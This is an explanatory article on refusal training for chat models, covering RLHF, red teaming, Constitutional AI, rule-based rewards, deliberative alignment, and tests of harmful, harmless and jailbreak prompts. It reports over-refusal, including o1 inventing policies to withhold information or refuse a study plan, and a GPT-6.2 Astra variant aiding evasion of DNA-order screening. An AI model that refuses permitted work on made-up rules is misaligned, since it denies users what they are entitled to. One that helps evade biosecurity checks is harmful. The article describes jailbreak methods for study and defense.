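# Refusal Training as a Defense Against Misuse of Chat Models

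## Training refusals from human examples and preferences

Refusal training is any fine-tuning that aims to make a language model decline harmful requests, such as a request for help planning a robbery. Developers also call it safety fine-tuning and use it as their baseline defense against the misuse of chat models.

Chat models need refusal training because developers build them from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from internet pages. If the text so far reads like the opening of a guide to a crime, the most likely continuation is more of the guide, and the training objective does not distinguish this from continuing a recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes predicting a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.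 Developers have to teach the model to follow instructions this way, and to refuse some of them, in a further round of training.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model itself refuses. A classifier safeguard is a separate program that screens prompts or answers and can block them regardless of what the model would say. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked mainly on training the model but also tested a separate screen for prompts. It compared a network's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on ordinary requests for help, and flagged prompts for which the two differed greatly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the screen scored about 0.85 without any harmful examples and 0.94 with ten.

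A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does the harmful thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists misuse among the aims of attackers against generative AI. It pairs classes of attack with mitigations and describes the limits of the mitigations in wide use. The key challenges it identifies include trade-offs between the qualities people want from a trustworthy system, and theoretical limits on how well any system can withstand inputs designed to break it. The guidance is voluntary, and each organization decides how much risk to accept. The taxonomy uses OpenAI's InstructGPT to illustrate how a developer trains a language model, and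 InstructGPT is also the best example of the basic method.

### Demonstrations, rankings and a reward

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model, in three steps, with a team of about 40 contractors as labelers.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The labelers wrote the answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. For the second step the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair says which of two answers a person liked better. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training minimizes

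$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer leads by one point, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Because the formula uses only the gap, a score of zero has no meaning of its own, which matters when a developer wants to set a cutoff between safe and unsafe answers.

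The third step is the reinforcement learning that gives the whole method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm shifts the weights toward answers with higher scores. Each answer earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. It is there because the reward model only approximates the labelers' taste. Without some restraint, optimization tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

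Nothing in this method deals specifically with harm, so what the model learns about harmful requests depends on what the labelers reward. In this case, OpenAI told labelers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues left teaching refusals for later because it required hard design decisions: applications differ in their risks, and a model might generalize too far and refuse innocuous requests.

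The results follow the instructions closely. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out rude or abusive text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt also asked for respectful language. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at doing what people asked, whether they wanted respectful text or toxic text, and the researchers called this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. They suggested either having people search for the model's worst behavior and training on what they find, or maximizing the reward under an explicit limit on harm. Other groups took up both remedies.

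### Where the harmful prompts come from

Ordinary customers supply few of the prompts that refusal training needs. Only 0.9% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning involved sensitive content, as did 6.9% of those used to train its reward model. Developers therefore turned to red teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix its failures.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early effort at Anthropic, in which 324 paid US crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and tried to get it to say something bad. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks in total. Anthropic also used the choices made against one of the models to train a preference model (its term for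 a reward model) that scores how harmless an answer is.

The workers attacked models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions, without knowing which they had. The first was a plain language model with a single example conversation in its prompt. The second had fourteen examples of good conduct in its prompt. The third used rejection sampling, generating sixteen answers and discarding the fourteen that the preference model scored as most harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed little change with size. The example conversations made little difference. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because their answers were evasive.

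The data support the claim that training reduced harmful output on average, but the claim that larger models gain more from it rests on the weaker of the two measures, the preference model's score. RLHF had trained these models to maximize that score. The attackers' own ratings, which do not depend on the preference model, showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings are also noisy. When reviewers went back over a sample of 1,000 transcripts, their agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no version, where 1 is perfect agreement.

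Coverage was also patchy. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models could write some. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions but, as far as the researchers could tell, lacked the expertise to judge the answers.

Automation makes it practical to test a model with many more questions. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to judge the replies. This found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. The method takes less work than writing attacks by hand, but it detects only the kind of harm its classifier recognizes, which here was offensive language.

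### The conflict between helpful and harmless

Red-team data let Anthropic train for refusals directly. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of preferences. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. For the other, they attacked the model and chose the more harmful answer, which counted as the worse answer in training. The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The workers used their own judgment of what was helpful or harmful, since they were given no definitions.

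The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance at predicting which answer people found less harmful, and the reverse was also true. When a user asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one, so a model trained only on helpfulness will reliably score it higher. Mixing the data largely solved the problem for preference models, especially large ones. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter preference model, but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

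The conflict came back when the team trained the assistant itself. Early on, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This is a form of over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, for which researchers later built dedicated benchmarks. One of the two causes Bai and colleagues identified is that refusing is easier than being helpful. A model can refuse by learning to recognize a suspicious request and give a stock reply, whereas being helpful takes competence, so training maximizes harmlessness first and then continues to optimize for it.

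The other cause was how the data was collected. Workers always steered toward the more harmful answer, so conversations deteriorated and the data contained almost no examples of a good response to a bad request. The model learned what to avoid, but not how to act as what the team called a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the person out of it. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

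The final models were helpful and much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone, which crowdworkers found far easier to attack. (*Constitutional AI* (2022) later started from models trained only to be helpful.) The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness came from the mix of training data, so the developer could adjust it only by changing the mix and training again.

### Harm as a limit instead of a preference

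A more direct approach uses a separate scoring model for each goal, but someone must then decide how to combine the scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites Meta's Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) as a case where developers had to set that balance by hand. The Safe RLHF method, from Peking University, instead sets a limit on harm and adjusts the balance during training.

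Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Annotators then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two criteria made the task clearer, and annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

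The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$ with the same pairwise loss as in InstructGPT. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$, with an extra term in the loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Zero now has a meaning, so a limit is possible:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The developer can tighten the limit by adjusting $d$. Dai and colleagues wanted to require $C \le 0$ for every answer, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead.

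The problem is solved with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which weights the penalty for harm. The model trains to maximize $R - \lambda C$, and between updates $\lambda$ rises if the average cost exceeds the limit and falls if it is below the limit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose every prompt is a harmful request with two possible answers. Complying has reward 3 and cost 2, and a refusal with an explanation has reward 1 and cost −1. Let the cost limit $d$ be 0, and let the weight on cost change by half the average cost at each update. At a weight of 0.5, complying is worth more than refusing, and the model complies 60% of the time. The average cost is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which is over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. Refusing is now worth more. If training then reduces compliance to 20%, the average cost falls to −0.4 and the weight falls to 0.7.

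| Price λ | Value of complying (3 − 2λ) | Value of refusing (1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The example also shows a weakness of the limit. The model satisfies it while still helping with the harm in 20% of its answers, because the safe answers offset the unsafe ones. With these numbers, any compliance rate up to one third would satisfy the limit. Setting $d$ to 0.5 lowers that maximum to one sixth.

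Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of training, with fresh red teaming before the second and third. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers then compared their adjustable penalty for harmful answers with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high fixed penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

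The test set consisted of prompts written for the same 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that were not used in training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming round. The 2.45% rate therefore applies to the kinds of request that the training targeted, in single-turn conversations.

Later work on Safe RLHF has mostly tried to provide the guarantees it lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the method and notes that it offers no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new variants converge for interactions that continue over time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has the stricter goal of keeping every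 version of the model that runs during training within the limits, including versions that exist only to gather feedback. These guarantees about the optimization hold for the prompts and the measure of harm that the developer has chosen. They do not necessarily extend to jailbreaks, which are attempts to find prompts the developer did not think of.

### How far a developer's own experiments reach

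Training experiments let a developer keep the starting model fixed and change one ingredient, which is about as close to establishing cause as this field gets. Someone who can only send prompts to the finished model cannot make this comparison. In one such experiment, Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the answers from their first round with a single overall preference, then trained again in the conventional way. Helpfulness improved about as hoped, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels for the two.

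Measurement is the weak point, because the evaluation often comes from the same source as the training. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their preference data in two and training a preference model on each half. They then optimized an assistant against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the model that had guided the training gave higher scores. The second model was not fully independent, since both halves of the data came from the same workers, and the team warned that the two models could share blind spots.

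Bai and colleagues say that they studied average behavior, which differs from the worst case because someone intent on misuse can keep trying. If each harmful prompt had an independent 2.45% chance of success, a person who sent a hundred of them would get at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker does better than someone trying prompts at random. Anthropic's own staff, probing informally, broke the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset Ganguli and colleagues released.

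Bai and colleagues also worried that their training had aligned the model only "on the surface", and that harmful tendencies remained and could emerge in subtler settings. Comparing answers cannot settle this, because a model that has lost a harmful tendency and one that only suppresses it can answer every test prompt identically.

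## Training refusals from written rules

Human preference data gives a model examples of what its developer wants but doesn't state the rule behind them, so the model has to infer the rule. The data is also expensive and goes out of date when the developer's policy changes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes two problems with such data at OpenAI. Some annotators who ranked answers to requests about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. In another case, the annotators' data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the trained model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Fixing such problems often requires relabeling data or collecting more.

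Developers have tried to avoid this by training from a safety specification, their written rules on what the model may and may not help with. In the first such method, an AI applies the rules to label training data. In later methods, the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgments of harm with written principles, 16 for each of its two stages, and kept human labels only for helpfulness. The method starts from a model trained only to be helpful.

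Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the helpful model agrees and names an app. The researchers then pick a principle at random and instruct the model to point out what is harmful in its answer. The model writes that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers next instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking. After four rounds of critique and revision, they fine-tune a base model on the original request paired with the revised answers. They leave the critiques out of this data, so the resulting model learns to give such answers immediately.

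Anthropic had a language model critique and revise its own responses to 182,831 red-team prompts. Crowdworkers had written about 42,500 of the prompts, and a language model had generated the rest. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made less difference. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision, without a critique, but the researchers kept the critiques because they might make the process easier to inspect.

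In the reinforcement stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Say that one answer to the wifi request is a flat refusal, while the other declines, gives a reason and suggests asking the neighbor for a guest password. A separate feedback model gets both answers in a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. If it gives the second answer a probability of 0.7, the preference model minimizes

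$$-0.7 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. A label of exactly 1 would push the gap wider without limit. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and the team had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the assistant from learning extreme responses.

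The rest is ordinary RLHF, with a preference model trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose between their answers, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They found the final models more harmless than the RLHF models, including the one trained on human harmlessness labels, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The supervised stage alone produced a model that was more harmful and less helpful than the RLHF model trained on both kinds of human label.

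The new assistant was also less evasive than Anthropic's earlier one. It was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. However, part of this difference reflects a change in Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers rather than the training method. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the RLHF model was trained on human labels collected before workers had this instruction, when they tended to reward evasion.

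With too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading samples.

### Rules as true-or-false statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the AI to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues wanted closer control over responses, including the tone of refusals. Their specification covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and assigns a type of response to each kind of request. The model should refuse some requests briefly, decline others with sympathy, and comply with the rest, including harmless requests that mention a harmful subject.

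They broke these rules into propositions, statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each one is true. Language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy, although size matters a great deal. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

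$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight.

The table gives invented scores to two refusals of a request for criminal advice. One reads, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The other calls the request reprehensible.

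| | Weight | Good refusal | Judgmental refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| States that it cannot help | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criticizes the user | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Rule-based reward | | 1.45 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary reward | | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1.65 | 0.20 |

The ordinary reward model slightly prefers the judgmental refusal, and the rules reverse the order. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt: one ideal refusal, for example, two flawed ones and one that complies. They then minimized

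$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

over pairs of answers. The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by a full point, as it does here with a lead of 1.45. There are so few weights that the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels in the process were for 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

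Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4: one trained without safety data, one with human safety labels, and one with the rule-based reward. Team members rated answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column shows results on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, scored using the propositions.

| Training | Safe answers, human rating | Harmless requests not refused, human rating | Safe answers, WildChat |
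|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that came with human labels, but they also made the model less safe. On the WildChat prompts, two other automated classifiers found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the rule-based model's answers and in about 1% of the human-label model's. The paper's main measure is an F1 score, a kind of average of safety and non-refusal. The rule-based model scored 97.1, the human-label model 91.7, and the model with no safety training 95.8, so by this measure the human safety labels made things worse. F1 counts a needless refusal as heavily as an unsafe answer, which may be reasonable for rude jokes, but few developers would accept that weighting for instructions that could get people killed.

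The method did help when the safety data was outdated. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on such data made the resulting assistant safer, and it over-refused 10% less.

### Deliberative alignment

Both methods use the rules to produce a training signal without showing them to the model. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deliberative Alignment* that this explains many failures of refusal training. A model that has to infer the rules from labeled examples handles unfamiliar requests poorly, and until recently it also had to answer immediately, however difficult the case. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working in a chain of thought before it answers. Deliberative alignment trains the model to consider the safety specification in its chain of thought.

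OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. It gives the model a user's request along with the relevant part of the specification, and the model generates a chain of thought and an answer. Because the prompt contains the rules, the reasoning tends to cite them. A grader with access to the specification filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model can now reproduce that reasoning only if it has learned the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a grader that has the specification rewards good answers. Humans write none of the reasoning or answers.

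OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of the method, contrasts it with Constitutional AI, which trains the model only on the labels, so the model doesn't learn the rules themselves. For the wifi request, Constitutional AI would teach the model to prefer one answer over another, while deliberative alignment would also teach it to identify the request as unauthorized access, recall the rule on such requests and apply it. In OpenAI's example, a user disguised a request for help evading the police with a simple cipher. The model decoded the text, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy and refused.

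A model that recalls rules from memory can invent ones that don't exist. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, describes an automated search for deception in about 100,000 responses. In 91 of them, the model withheld information to comply with a policy it had invented. In a similar case, a user asked for a study plan for a university application, and o1 refused after wrongly concluding that a rule prohibited it.

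OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) built this benchmark, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, because earlier tests exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. Those tests often counted an attack as successful even if the answer was useless, and jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make a model less capable. StrongREJECT uses prompts that request specific harmful information and scores answers by how much useful information they contain. OpenAI reports a stricter score, which measures safety against only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), and higher is better in both columns.

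| Model | StrongREJECT, safe answers | XSTest, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The improvement on StrongREJECT is large and did not come from refusing more. OpenAI also compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 offered a better combination of resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer harmless requests than had been available before. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after o1 and made it larger than its predecessors, but trained it with methods similar to GPT-4o's. Its size and later release evidently were not enough to match o1's result.

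We cannot tell from the table how much learning the rules matters and how much the ability to reason does, since o1 has both advantages. Guan and colleagues addressed this with ablations, experiments that leave out part of the training to see what it contributes. They concluded that fine-tuning on reasoning about the rules gives the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning.

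### Outside tests of safety reasoning

Researchers outside OpenAI have found some support for the idea that refusal training leaves models' safety knowledge unused. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues took models with ordinary refusal training, generated several answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak and kept the best. The more answers they generated, the safer the result. The models could evidently produce safe answers to these attacks, but did not do so consistently.

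Reasoning alone does not make a model safe and can make it less safe. Some open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, recognize in their chain of thought that a request is harmful, then invent an innocent purpose the user never mentioned and comply. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open reasoning models on about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, selected with a GPT-4o-based scoring system. Safety improved by 40% on average across four benchmarks, while reasoning ability fell by 1.1% on average across five tasks. If a dataset this small is enough, developers without OpenAI's resources can use the approach.

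Others have had less success with fine-tuning alone. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that it improved the safety of reasoning models inconsistently and damaged their reasoning. They recommend reinforcement learning instead, which fits with OpenAI's use of a second stage. They also note that harmful material can appear in the chain of thought even when the final answer looks harmless. This matters most for open models, where the user can read the whole chain of thought. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that some unsafe behavior persists after this kind of training and traces it to the base model.

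### Safe completions

OpenAI's first version of deliberative alignment still rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse. That choice is hard with dual-use requests, where the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. A person who asks how to open a lock without its key may be a hobbyist, a burglar or locked out, and the question alone is not enough to tell which.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that evaluates the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method, which still uses fine-tuning to teach the model to reason about the specification but changes the reward in the second stage. Unsafe answers are penalized according to the severity of the harm, and answers within the rules get a higher reward the more helpful they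 are. Help can be indirect, such as pointing to a safer alternative. In the lock example, a model might explain in general terms how the mechanism works and recommend a locksmith, but leave out instructions for picking it.

In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Penalizing answers by severity is meant to keep harmful content mild, on the assumption that some will get through. The penalty applies to one answer at a time, so it does not directly measure what someone could piece together from many partial answers.

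Other groups have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, partly in response to findings that refusal-centered training can be shallow and brittle. Its own method keeps the refusal and shapes what the model says with it. OpenAI kept using its approach after GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes the safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's.

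### Developers testing against their own rules

Most of the comparisons above come from the company that invented the method, and they measure compliance with that company's own rules. An answer counts as unsafe in OpenAI's system cards if it violates OpenAI's policy. A model trained on the text of that policy has an advantage over a competitor's model trained on a different one, even if the two are equally harmless by a neutral standard. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that their training and evaluation overlapped more closely, since their automated evaluation reused the propositions that had supplied the training reward, so they added human ratings and outside benchmarks.

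The scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 0.97 on jailbreaks collected from human red teamers, although their StrongREJECT scores differed. On OpenAI's standard refusal evaluation, o1's score for answering harmless requests was 0.93 in December 2024 and 0.79 in February 2025. Either the test or the model had changed, so figures from different system cards may not be comparable.

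Zvi Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, was that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks designed against models that do not reason about a specification, and that attackers would now look for ones that work on models that do. OpenAI's later red teaming supports this. The GPT-4.5 card includes a set of attacks that testers had developed against o3-mini, another model in the o-series. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 50% of them, o1 to 63%, and o3-mini to 26%.

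## Tests with harmful, harmless and adversarial prompts

Anyone with access to a chat model can test its refusals by sending it prompts, without knowing how the developer trained it. The prompts range from plain harmful requests to long automated attacks. Current models handle the plain requests well but still have more trouble with the attacks.

### Plain requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports tests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran these tests without its classifier safeguards. It reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of responses to harmful prompts that do not help with the harm, and the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts from the same areas. It tested most models both through the programming interface (API) with no added instructions and on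 the claude.ai website, where Anthropic puts a system prompt containing safety instructions before every conversation.

| Model | Harmless responses, bare | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, bare | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
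| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The bare results come closest to measuring refusal training alone. In them, Fable 5.1, the newest of the four models, has the lowest harmless response rate. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly to catch more kinds of failure, and many of the answers it marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use, so some of the 5.33% reflects disagreement over where harm reduction ends.

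The system prompt cut that failure rate to 0.47%, about an eleventh of its earlier level, without changing the model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 looked equally safe with the system prompt, but their failure rates differ by more than two percentage points without it. A company that builds a product on the API gets the model without safety instructions unless it writes its own. Anthropic announced the successors to these models in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

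OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests without system-level safeguards, but with much harder prompts. OpenAI's older tests had become too easy, so it built new ones around real conversations in which its existing models still answered badly. The error rates therefore do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, and they are not comparable with Anthropic's. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

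A newer model can refuse fewer harmful requests than its predecessors, however. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before the model's release in November 2026. One benchmark asks for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with the biological classifiers switched off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and a user could apply that help to the dangerous sequence.

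SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied an updated variant that refused 100% of the requests. Because this result comes from the same benchmark that exposed the problem, it is weaker evidence about other requests. The variants with production safeguards refused every request throughout because the system blocked them, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared.

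### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate is already 0%, so that test can't detect further improvement. Harder tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote XSTest by hand, with 250 safe prompts of ten types. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its standard system prompt and 14% without it.

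Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench*. A language model generated harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones on the same subject, and a panel of other models then removed any that still looked harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 especially likely to draw refusals. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 truly harmful prompts. Models of the time that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings).

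That result describes models from 2024 and earlier. The deliberative alignment results had already shown that a model can resist jailbreaks better without becoming less helpful, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the trade-off is now small on plain requests. Some trade-off remains, because the claude.ai system prompt increases both harmless responses and over-refusals for all four models in the table.

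The way developers word the refusals they train on may partly cause false refusals. An experiment in September 2026 traced false refusals to the stock refusal sentence in the training data. When the same sentence follows thousands of different harmful prompts, the model probably learns to produce it in response to whatever those prompts have in common, including words such as "kill" that also occur in harmless prompts. If so, a developer can reduce false refusals by varying the wording of the refusals, without removing any harmful prompts from the training set.

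### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Harmless prompts that look harmful cause over-refusal, while many jailbreaks disguise harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails against these jailbreaks.

They called the first failure mode "competing objectives." Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On most prompts these aims do not conflict. But an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation, and the model may then comply. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's early preference data is a milder form of the same problem, because no one was trying to create it.

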